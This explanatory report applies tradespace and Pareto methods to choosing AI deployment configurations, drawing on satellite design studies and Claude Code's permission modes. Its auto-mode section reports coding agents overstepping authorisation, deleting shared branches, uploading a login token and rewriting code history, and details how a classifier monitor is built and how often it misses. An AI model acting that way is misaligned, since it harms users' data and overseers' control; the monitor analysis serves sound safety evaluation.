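# Choosing AI deployment configurations by weighing safety against capability

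## What is being chosen when an AI system is deployed?

A developer that has finished training an AI model still has to decide how to offer it. The same model can answer questions in a chat window, run commands on a programmer's computer or work unattended in a company's database, and the developer can open it to everyone or only to vetted customers. Each arrangement gives a different mix of usefulness and risk. Engineers and decision analysts have long faced similar choices, and three of their methods apply to AI deployment: tradespace exploration, which scores a large set of possible designs before anyone chooses one; Pareto analysis, which removes every design for which there is an alternative at least as good on all criteria and better on at least one; and multi-attribute utility elicitation, which uses one party's stated preferences to give each design a single score.

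For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models released in November 2026 are the same underlying model under different names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is available to organisations that apply through a verification programme and have a beneficial use in one of those fields.

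Fable and Mythos are two deployment configurations of the same model. A *deployment configuration* is the full set of choices about how a developer or operator offers a model:

- who has access: the public, paying customers, or organisations that have passed a check;
- which tools the model may use, and with what rights;
- who or what approves its actions: a person, another AI model, a fixed rule, or nobody;
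- which filters screen requests and answers, how strict they are, and whether a flagged request meets a refusal or a *fallback*, meaning that a less capable model answers instead;
- what the operator logs, and for how long.

Even three options for each of these five choices would give 3⁵ = 243 configurations of one model. The developer rarely makes all the choices alone. A business that builds a product on the model adds its own tools and reviewers, which the developer may not see. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, that an agent that looks autonomous to the company may have a human reviewer downstream.

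### What a model can do and what users receive

Test results usually describe a model running with few restrictions. Users receive what remains after filters, permissions and approvals, plus whatever human reviewers add. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a proposal for governing decisions that people delegate to AI, recommends separately measuring what the model can do before correction and what the whole system delivers after it.

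A safer configuration can be only slightly less capable. CaMeL, a defence that stops attackers from tricking an AI agent into leaking data, lowers task completion on the AgentDojo benchmark from 84% to 77%. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) cites those figures to argue that safety and usefulness need not conflict. If a regulated company refuses to run an unprotected agent, it gets no benefit from the 84%, so everything the protected agent completes is a gain. This argument holds for a company that would otherwise deploy nothing, but one already running the unprotected agent would see task completion fall by seven percentage points.

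ExxonMobil's internal reviews assess what an AI system can do separately from what it is allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Reviewers give each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. The capability level limits how high the autonomy level can be. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, who is accountable and whether anyone could reverse the system's actions. An application that is too risky even at A1, where a person starts every task, goes back for redesign.

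The company runs two of its working systems one level below their ceiling. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry out the whole job from a stated goal (C4), but a person supervises it and approves the consequential repairs (A3) because a badly chosen repair can corrupt the systems that depend on the data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can plan and use tools (C3) but only gives advice (A2) because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the part is down the well. Zheng and colleagues explain both decisions but report no error rates at either level, so the cases illustrate the reasoning more than they test it.

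Deployers may often hold AI systems below their full capability. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work by Claude Code, its programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Duration is a rough proxy for autonomy, as the company acknowledges, because a better model may also finish the same work sooner.

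### Oversight and autonomy

*Oversight* means that people or other automated systems check an AI system's actions before, during or after they happen. *Autonomy* is how far the system acts without a person deciding or approving. More of one need not mean less of the other. An operator who replaces a human approver with an automated check raises autonomy and still has oversight, though of a different kind and perhaps quality.

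The timing of oversight can also change as users gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. Harder tasks might explain part of these differences.

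*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a widely used scale of autonomy. It defines an agent as an AI system that takes actions in some environment, and treats the agent's autonomy as a decision for its designers, separate from its capability. To show this, the paper uses an example in which the user wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

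| Level | User's role | How the work on the report proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches, summaries and code when the user wants them. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both work. The user can edit the plan directly and take over any task. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for preferences and feedback. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over. |
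| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it: a missing password, or a consequential action that needs a signature. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

An agent's autonomy level alone is a poor guide to risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a single click of approval to do so. In practice, the two are about equally risky. An approver who has stopped paying attention adds little safety, and Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of level 4.

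The proposed method for measuring autonomy raises a further difficulty because it measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to a designer's decision. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement step by step until the agent passes a set success rate, and assigns the level based on the involvement it needed. An operator choosing a configuration needs to know both how much autonomy the agent can sustain and how much to allow.

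### Autonomy and agency

An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision and do no harm. Feng and colleagues describe such an agent as high in autonomy but low in *agency*, their word for the capacity to act intentionally. In practice, agency depends on the agent's tools. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rate agency on a second scale, which covers what the system can perceive and especially what it can change. At level 1, the model works only with text that someone supplies. Level 2 adds safe local tools, and level 3 adds read-only access to outside sources. At level 4, the agent can write to outside systems in ways that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. At level 5, it can make payments, file final submissions and alter official records.

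Feng and colleagues treat the two scales as independent. Safin and Balta accept that a designer can set them separately but argue that in regulated work the sensible range of one depends on the other. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a person has to catch its mistakes, so the mistakes it is able to make should be smaller. They mark four example positions:

- **A, the baseline**, has little autonomy and little agency. A person pastes in a document and copies out the summary. This is hardly worth deploying.
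- **B, the "supertool"**, has high agency and low autonomy. It updates records or sends formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step.
- **C, the autonomous monitor**, has high autonomy and read-only access. It scans new legislation continuously and posts briefings for staff.
- **D, the transformative agent**, has a great deal of both. It might handle a procurement filing from beginning to end, writing to official records while a person merely watches. Safin and Balta consider this the most valuable position and, at present, the hardest to reach in practice.

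Across this grid they draw curves of equal viability. All configurations on a curve are equally preferable in a given setting under its legal constraints, so an operator can move along the curve by trading some agency for autonomy. A more capable model shifts the curves, because a task that once needed human approval may become reliable enough to run without it. The curves are sketches with no formula behind them. Drawing them also depends on an unstated judgement about how much useful work justifies how much risk, so two officials could reasonably draw them differently.

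In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, the configuration changed as evidence came in. A public body wanted an agent to sort incoming documents and email each to the right department. The designers considered having an expert approve every email. They dropped that step as the sorting became more accurate, and the agent now sends a document to an expert only when its confidence falls below a threshold. The emails go to people, who can notice a misdirected document. If the agent had been writing to official case records, Safin and Balta would have added a draft stage, which makes a level 5 action level 4 until someone confirms it.

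*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) frames the same choice in terms of cost and proposes setting autonomy separately for each class of task, at the point where expected harm balances the cost of review. Finding that point requires estimates of both, which a position on a grid of levels does not provide.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Autonomy and agency are settings that a designer controls, whereas an *attribute* is a measurable outcome that someone affected by the choice cares about, such as tasks completed or harmful actions per 10,000 tasks. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a shop is considering three configurations of an assistant that handles refunds.

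| Configuration | Tasks completed per 100 | Harmful actions per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Draft only: staff carry out every refund | 60 | 2 |
| Approval above a limit: staff approve large refunds | 85 | 6 |
| Keyword filter: no staff, and a crude filter blocks suspicious refunds | 80 | 9 |

The keyword filter completes fewer tasks than approval above a limit and lets through more harm. It is *dominated*, meaning that another configuration is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A shop that cares only about these two attributes has no reason to choose it. Neither of the two remaining configurations dominates the other, and they form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates.

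Let z(x) list the attributes of configuration x, with a minus sign before any that should be small, so that larger is always better. Here z(x) = (tasks completed, −harmful actions). Configuration y dominates x if zᵢ(y) ≥ zᵢ(x) for every attribute i and zᵢ(y) > zᵢ(x) for at least one. *AEP* (2026), a research proposal on cooperation between AI agents, uses this definition but applies it only to policies that have already qualified as safe. It also warns that a developer cannot see the true values, only estimates from a limited sample. At the harm rates in the table, a trial of 500 tasks would more likely than not show no harmful actions, whichever configuration the shop tried.

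For every 10,000 tasks, switching from "draft only" to "approval above a limit" results in 2,500 more completed tasks and four more harmful actions, or one for every 625 extra tasks completed. Neither configuration dominates the other, so whether the exchange is good depends on how bad the harmful actions are and who suffers them. The frontier also depends on which attributes the shop compares. If it adds staff time, the keyword filter returns to the frontier because it uses none.

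Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this way of thinking to AI developers. It advises them to first try to "expand the Pareto frontier", typically by making a safe design perform better. When they must then pick one design from the frontier, it recommends measuring the trade-off in conditions as close as possible to the real deployment.

### Where the methods come from and who uses them

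The theory comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically. Its standard work on conflicting goals is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which AI researchers still cite, for example in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025). In the early 2000s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combined these ideas with computer models of spacecraft to compare many possible designs by their cost and their value to users. Ross, McManus and colleagues describe in *Revisiting the Tradespace Exploration Paradigm* how the approach later spread to other problems, including a rail link between Chicago and its airport.

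Companies deploying AI use parts of this approach, mostly without its formal methods. The clearest example is Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which plots the product's permission modes by task autonomy and security, uses colour to show how much effort each takes to maintain, and calls the result a "tradeoff space". The chart has no weights or utility scores. ExxonMobil's reviewers assign levels and judge whether a risk is acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve companies' published policies and finds that they share capability thresholds, which require specified protections once a model can do some dangerous thing. These thresholds set a minimum and do not weigh benefits against harms.

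The full method remains a proposal. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) sets out a weighted score of benefits minus expected harm, subject to fixed limits, but illustrates its calculations with hypothetical values. The method's name can also mislead. *Agile Tradespace Exploration for Space Rendezvous Mission Design via Transformers* (Takubo and Pavone, 2025) uses AI to help design space missions and does not study AI deployment. There appears to be no published multi-attribute utility study in which a developer or regulator chose an AI deployment configuration. This is less certain for regulators, whose work is scattered across many agencies and may use other names for the method.

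The way organisations approve systems may be part of the explanation. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) observes that each party in an approval process judges whether a proposed deployment is acceptable, rather than providing a complete utility function. A safety team or compliance office can do this without stating how much usefulness it would give up for a little less risk.

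## How is a tradespace built and read?

Tradespace exploration scores many possible deployments instead of approving or rejecting one at a time. The set includes poor options because they help show what the good ones gain and give up. A student project at MIT left a detailed record of the steps and what went wrong.

### The X-TOS satellite

In spring 2002, a graduate class at MIT designed a satellite called X-TOS for scientists at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The scientists had three instruments for measuring the density of the upper atmosphere and wanted data to better predict how much it slows low-flying satellites. *Multi-Attribute Tradespace Exploration as Front End for Effective Space System Design* (Ross, Hastings and colleagues, 2004) describes X-TOS as the first project to apply the paper's whole process.

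The class started with the user's needs and left the hardware for later. After several rounds of discussion with the scientist responsible for the instruments, it settled on five attributes. Each had a range, from the worst value he would accept to the best he could use. The class's own account, Daouk, Derleth and colleagues (2002), in *X-TOS 16.89 Final Design Report*, gives these ranges:

| Attribute | Worst acceptable | Best |
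|---|---:|---:|
| Time between first and last measurement | 6 months | 11 years |
| Altitude of the measurements | 1,000 km | 150 km |
| Span of latitudes covered | 0° | 180° |
| Time near the equator per day | 0 hours | 24 hours |
| Delay before data reach the ground | 120 hours | 1 hour |

The class then listed the design variables, which are the choices that the designers control. X-TOS had nine: the highest and lowest points of the orbit, its tilt relative to the equator, how much manoeuvring the fuel allows, the antenna, the communications network, the type of propulsion, the power source, and whether to launch one satellite or two. The class decided what belonged on the list by scoring each variable's effect on each attribute from 0 to 9. A variable that scored low on every attribute was a candidate for removal, while low scores from every variable on an attribute meant that the list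 lacked a variable with a strong effect on it.

The class then enumerated the combinations. Continuous variables such as altitude first had to be divided into levels. The class spaced the altitude levels every 50 km at low altitudes, where the user's satisfaction changed fastest, and every 300 km higher up. There were about 10,000 single-satellite missions. Evaluating every possible pair of satellites would have taken more computing power than was available, so the class allowed only pairs of identical satellites and evaluated a sample of the largest group. The total came to 50,488 designs.

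A chain of computer models calculated the attributes of each design from its orbit, mass and launch vehicle, and another model estimated its cost. The class discarded satellites that no US rocket could launch and single satellites that would last less than six months. It then combined the five attributes of each remaining design into a single utility score, based on preferences the user had stated in a two-hour interview. Finally, it plotted the designs with cost on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical. The Pareto frontier is the upper left edge of the cloud of points.

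### Asking why designs lie on the frontier

In *Revisiting the Tradespace Exploration Paradigm*, Ross and colleagues suggest an order for reading such a plot. The analyst picks a few attractive points and looks up which designs they are, then lists every design on the frontier from the cheapest to the most useful and groups similar ones into families. The variables that change from one end of the frontier to the other show what the decision maker is trading off. The plot shows only correlations, so people who understand the system have to explain them.

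The frontier of the first X-TOS plot was a single point. One design had both the highest utility and the lowest cost, so there was nothing to trade. McManus (2004), in *"SSPARC Book" Material for Lecture 5*, a draft textbook chapter for the MIT course, traces this to two limits. The user cared a great deal about measurements from low altitude and little about how long the satellite lasted, so the best plan was always to fly lower and carry more fuel to counter the drag. But the six-month minimum lifetime kept designs from flying any lower, and the class had capped the fuel at 1,000 metres per second of speed change. The winning design was at both limits. It was also the cheapest, because a satellite with less fuel could have survived six months only at altitudes that cost more to reach.

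The students based the fuel cap on their estimate of what small and medium US rockets could lift. During detailed design, they found that values above 1,200 metres per second were workable. The apparent optimum therefore depended partly on where they had stopped enumerating designs.

It also depended on a misunderstanding. When the class showed the user its chosen design, he realised that the interview had not captured how much he valued a long lifetime. The class entered his revised preferences and recalculated the whole tradespace within a day. Three designs that had been almost equal in utility now formed a frontier along which each extra year of data cost more. The class could keep the satellite models and change only the scoring, whereas such a late change would have been very disruptive in a conventional project.

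The class also used the tradespace to judge an earlier decision. In 1994 the same user had flown a similar set of instruments on a satellite called STEP-1, which failed soon after launch. Some details of its design were unknown, so the class tried every possible value for them. Every version was dominated, meaning that a better satellite was available for the same money. Ross and colleagues note in the 2004 paper that STEP-1 also carried a second payload, and sharing the satellite may have forced compromises that the plot did not account for.

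### Yield and the fuzzy frontier

The *yield* of a tradespace is the fraction of the designs considered that are acceptable. *Tradespace analysis of GNSS Space Segment Architectures* (Pereira and Selva, 2020) considered seven decisions in designing a satellite navigation system, including the altitude and number of satellites. Each decision had between three and thirteen options, which gives 44,226 combinations. The satellites did not divide evenly among the orbits in 5,103 of these. Simple rules removed another 34,101 that would have left gaps in coverage or cost more than $60 billion. Among the 5,022 designs left, 4,644 had satellites positioned to allow accurate enough navigation, so the yield was 10.5% of the original 44,226.

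Pereira and Selva enumerated every design because they wanted to understand the trade-offs, although an optimisation algorithm could have found the best designs faster. By doing so, they found that satellites at an altitude of about two Earth radii could beat existing navigation systems on cost, robustness and accuracy. Systems built after the American GPS had mostly copied its medium-high orbits, which were chosen in the 1970s.

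A low yield can mean that the requirements are too strict. In a study of radar satellites, Ross and colleagues noticed that two requirements had removed all the cheap designs from one user's tradespace. The user wanted to detect very slow-moving objects, which ruled out small antennas, and to find targets quickly, which ruled out fleets of fewer than ten satellites. Relaxing either limit would have brought cheaper systems back. Ross and colleagues insist that only the user can decide to do that, though an analyst can show what each requirement rules out.

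If estimates are uncertain, a strict Pareto frontier may exclude designs that are as good as those on it, or better. Smaling introduced *fuzzy* Pareto optimality to address this in *System architecture analysis and selection under uncertainty*, a 2005 MIT thesis about a hydrogen-assisted car engine. Ross and colleagues define a K-percent fuzzy frontier as all designs that differ from some frontier design by at most K percent of the total cost range and at most K percent of the total utility range. At K = 0, only the ordinary frontier remains.

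Measurement error is one reason to consider designs that are not on the frontier. Another is that the frontier depends on the user and their circumstances, so it may differ for another user, or for the same user two years later. McManus adds that the attributes may leave out some qualities, such as how easily a team could upgrade the system. A design slightly inside the frontier may have more of these qualities.

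Neighbouring designs on the frontier can also differ greatly in structure. McManus describes a study of a proposed space telescope for finding Earth-like planets, in which some designs on the frontier put all the mirrors on one frame and others spread them over several spacecraft. Once a team had committed to one structure, a change in budget would probably leave it with a system off the frontier. Spending may therefore be less flexible than it appeared from the cost per image, which was about $0.5 million anywhere along the frontier.

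### Six ways to deploy a coding agent

The same steps work for an AI agent. Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix bugs and has six deployment configurations to choose from. It cares about two attributes: the percentage of tasks the agent completes, and the number of serious unintended harms, such as deleted data or leaked passwords, it causes per 10,000 tasks. All the numbers are invented.

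| Configuration | Tasks completed (%) | Serious harms per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: read-only assistant | 30 | 1 |
| B: a human approves every action | 55 | 12 |
| C: sandbox without network access | 60 | 3 |
| D: a classifier checks actions and a human approves the plan | 75 | 5 |
| E: a classifier alone checks actions | 85 | 9 |
| F: no checks | 88 | 40 |

A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment in which the agent can do little damage to anything outside. The classifier is a second AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous.

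B is dominated because C completes more tasks with a quarter of the harm, and D and E also beat B on both attributes. The other five, A, C, D, E and F, form the frontier. In that order, each completes more tasks than the one before but also causes more harm, so none dominates another.

Each step along this frontier adds more harm per extra task completed than the one before. For every 10,000 tasks, moving from A to C completes 3,000 more tasks and adds two harms, or one harm per 1,500 extra tasks. The rate rises to one harm per 750 extra tasks from C to D, and one per 250 from D to E. Removing the last check, from E to F, completes only 300 more tasks and adds 31 harms, about one for every ten extra tasks. F is on the frontier because no other configuration completes 88% of tasks, but that alone is not a reason to recommend it.

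Yield depends on what the company will accept. If it requires at least 50% of tasks to be completed and allows at most ten harms, C, D and E remain and the yield is one half. If it lowers the harm limit to four, only C remains.

B might still deserve a second look for reasons the two attributes leave out. C has no network access, so it cannot handle a bug that involves an outside service, and a customer's contract might require a named person to approve each change. Whether B belongs on a fuzzy frontier depends on its distance from C, its closest rival, which is 5 percentage points and 9 harms away. The full ranges are 58 points (30 to 88) and 39 harms (1 to 40), so these gaps are 9% and 23% of their ranges. B therefore enters the fuzzy frontier at K = 23, which is far more than ordinary measurement error would justify.

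Under this definition, an extreme option that nobody intends to choose can make mediocre ones look close to the frontier. Most of the range in harms here comes from F. Without F, the harms would run only from 1 to 12, and B would need a K of about 55 to qualify. The company would do better to set the tolerance in the attributes' own units, based on how far off its measurements could be.

### What a weighted sum cannot find

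The usual shortcut for choosing among frontier designs is to give each attribute a weight and add up the results. With two attributes, one number is enough. Let T be the percentage of tasks completed, H the number of harms per 10,000 tasks, and λ the number of percentage points the company would give up to avoid one of those harms:

score = T − λH

Each value of λ picks out the configuration with the highest score.

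| Value of λ | Best configuration |
|---|---|
| below 0.1 | F |
| 0.1 to 2.5 | E |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | D |
| 7.5 to 15 | C |
| above 15 | A |

Each boundary is the value of λ at which two options have equal scores. For example, D and C tie when 75 − 5λ = 60 − 3λ, which gives λ = 7.5. The boundary between F and E is 3/31, or just under 0.1. B never has the highest score because it is a dominated option.

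A seventh configuration, G, is a sandbox that can reach a short list of approved websites. It completes 70% of tasks with 4.8 harms. Nothing dominates G, since D causes slightly more harm and C completes fewer tasks. Yet no value of λ makes G the best choice, because λ would have to be below about 5.6 for G to beat C (70 − 4.8λ > 60 − 3λ) and above 25 for G to beat D (70 − 4.8λ > 75 − 5λ).

G can never have the best weighted score because it lies in a dent in the frontier. On a plot with tasks on the horizontal axis and harms on the vertical, a straight line from C to D passes through 4.33 harms at 70% of tasks, and G lies above it. Points with equal weighted scores also lie on a straight line. As that line moves in from the side with more tasks and fewer harms, it always touches C or D before G.

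Bazgan, Ruzika and colleagues (2021), in *The Power of the Weighted Sum Scalarization for Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, follow standard usage in calling a frontier option *supported* if some set of positive weights selects it and *unsupported* if none does. A weighted sum with positive weights never selects a dominated option, but it can miss good options that are unsupported.

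How much that matters depends on how deep the dent is. Bazgan and colleagues prove that with two objectives, both to be minimised, for any alternative there is a supported option that is at most about twice as bad on each objective. They show that no comparable guarantee holds in general for objectives to be maximised. The invented company would lose very little by overlooking G, because D completes five percentage points more and its harm rate is only 4% higher.

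Unlike satellites, software also lets the company split its tasks between configurations. If it sent a random third of them to C and the rest to D, it would on average complete 70% of tasks with 4.33 harms, matching G on tasks completed but causing less harm. This wouldn't work if every task had to run under the same rules, as might happen when a customer has approved only one set-up.

A company that wants a single configuration can find G by setting a limit on one attribute and optimising the other. If it requires at least 65% of tasks to be completed, the candidates are D, E, F and G, and G has the least harm at 4.8. Limiting harm instead can also select G, but the result is sensitive to the exact limit. A limit of 4.9 harms selects G, while a limit of 5 also admits D, which completes more tasks. By moving the limit step by step, an analyst can find every point on the frontier, including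 those in dents.

Another rule measures how far each option falls short of an ideal one and counts only its worst shortfall. The ideal here combines the best values of each attribute, which are 88% of tasks and one harm. Suppose one extra harm counts as much as five percentage points of tasks. G falls short by 18 points on tasks and by 3.8 × 5 = 19 on harm, so its worst shortfall is 19. The worst shortfall is 20 for D, 28 for C and larger for the others, so the rule selects G. Its drawback is that it ignores improvements on any attribute except the one with the worst shortfall.

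### Where the numbers come from

The X-TOS class could fill in the table of attributes for thousands of satellites that nobody had built, because the laws of orbital motion apply equally to all of them. Its models were still rough. Daouk and colleagues put the typical error in spacecraft cost estimates at 20–40% and advise using the estimates only to compare designs. Rough estimates are often good enough for this, because an error that affects all designs alike doesn't change their order.

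A developer has no equivalent of orbital mechanics for calculating the number of harms from a list of permissions, filters and approval rules, so it mostly has to measure them. Measuring rare harms takes many tasks. For the difference between C's three harms per 10,000 tasks and D's five to be twice its standard error, the company would need to run about 80,000 tasks under each configuration, assuming that harms occur independently. Running that many tasks for all 243 combinations of five choices with three options each would take more than 19 million tasks.

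Testing each safeguard alone and calculating the combinations takes fewer tests, but the result depends on how often the safeguards miss the same harms. D, for example, combines a classifier with human approval of the plan. Without checks the agent causes 40 harms, and the classifier alone lets 9 of them through. Suppose a separate test found that human approval alone lets through 20. If the two safeguards fail independently, the combination lets through 40 × (9/40) × (20/40) = 4.5 harms. But the actual number could be anywhere from 0, if the human catches everything the classifier misses, to 9, if the human misses all of it too. That range is wide enough to put D ahead of A or level with E. It also assumes that people check plans just as carefully when they know a classifier is backing them up.

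Designers tend to drop options that are hard to model from the tradespace before comparing them. The X-TOS class liked the idea of an orbit that starts high and slowly decays, which promised both a long life and some measurements at very low altitude. The class gave it up because it could not predict how such an orbit would decay, though the mission was meant to collect data that would improve such predictions. It left out satellites on tethers for a similar reason. An AI developer faces the same temptation to compare only the options its test suite can run. It might include a filter, which is easy to test overnight, and leave out human review because it can't easily test how a team of reviewers performs in its sixth month on the job.

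A model can also make a bad design look good. While testing the X-TOS software, the students found a satellite design 60 feet long because they had forgotten to limit its size. McManus therefore recommends testing extreme cases as well as typical ones. An AI evaluation might similarly fail to count a kind of harm. If the company's test recorded deleted files but not leaked passwords, a configuration that leaked passwords freely could land on the frontier.

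The engineers' remedies partly apply to AI. McManus advises starting with a fast, crude model of the whole tradespace and adding detail only in the promising regions. For an AI developer, that could mean running short trials of many configurations, then long trials of a few. Because short trials often show no harms, the developer would have to choose those few based on task completion, deliberate attacks that make failures more frequent, or judgement.

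Pereira and Selva checked their model against GPS and the European Galileo system, whose properties were already known. A developer can likewise compare its test results with the record of configurations already in use. That record covers only the harms that somebody noticed, and it goes out of date because attackers, unlike the drag on a satellite, adapt to the design they face, such as a filter.

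## How do human approval and automated checks compare?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a real counterpart to the invented coding agent. Its users also choose between human approval, a sandbox, a classifier and no checks. Anthropic and outside researchers have measured how well several of these work.

| Mode | What checks an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user approves most file edits, network requests and shell commands (typed instructions that can run any program) | Frequent interruptions |
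| Sandbox | The operating system limits what a command can reach | Each new capability needs configuring, and network access weakens the isolation |
| No checks | Almost nothing | No protection |
| Auto mode | Fixed rules and a classifier | The classifier makes mistakes |

Auto mode is the newest of these. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it began as a preview for teams on 24 March 2026 and became available to all users on 10 July. A user can combine it with a sandbox, because the sandbox limits what an action can reach, whereas the other modes determine whether the action runs at all. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, also describes rules that block chosen commands in every mode.

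Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to guard against *overeager* behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one incident from the company's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

### How auto mode decides

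As Anthropic described it in March, auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, though auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any program run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and undo them later.
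3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the tool results because they may contain hostile text. This leaves the classifier with less information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

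It works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without any reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step. If the second stage also blocks it, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Any such safeguard has two error rates. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 actions from its employees' everyday work, and the miss rate on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

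| | False positive rate | Miss rate, overeager actions | Miss rate, artificial leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage blocked, so it reduces false positives and adds misses. It cuts wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless ones, but lets through about ten more of every 100 overeager actions. By choosing both stages, Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions.

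The 17% is a rough figure because it represents only about nine of the 52 actions. It may also be too low, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent does so by overwriting the code's shared history, which is related to the request but not authorised by it.

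### What people catch

The main evidence on human approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

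| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%.

Adding human approval to auto mode would have helped very little. Together they stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If the testers had caught the 116 commands that auto mode missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have stopped about 17 of them. The two safeguards tended to miss the same commands, so multiplying their separate miss rates would make the combination look safer than it was.

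The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is known as *approval fatigue*. Fatigue only partly explains the testers' low blocking rates, because they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking people less often would not be enough to make their approval reliable.

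Anthropic gives no false positive rate for either side of this experiment. The rate matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The 0.4% false positive rate from March suggests that auto mode did not succeed by blocking everything, although that figure comes from different actions and an earlier version.

### What users do with their own settings

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve them without reading. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report the same problem at Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

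Users' responses to plans are more informative. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may dislike the approach rather than see a danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. Claude Code lets a user approve a plan and leave the individual actions to auto mode, which is close to configuration D in the invented example.

Experienced users also let Claude Code run without approvals more often, according to Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy. They interrupted it more often too, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that they still left more than 90% of its steps alone. In the same study, among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic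 concluded that regulators should not require approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety.

By June, many users had removed much of the manual check themselves. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with no checks at all, and for these users, switching to auto mode adds a check.

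### Does auto mode dominate manual approval?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. Anthropic says that by November the default in Claude Code also covered interactive sessions for business customers and through other cloud providers. However, automated runs with no person present start in manual mode, where any action that needs approval fails unless someone has arranged for it in advance. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law also start in manual mode.

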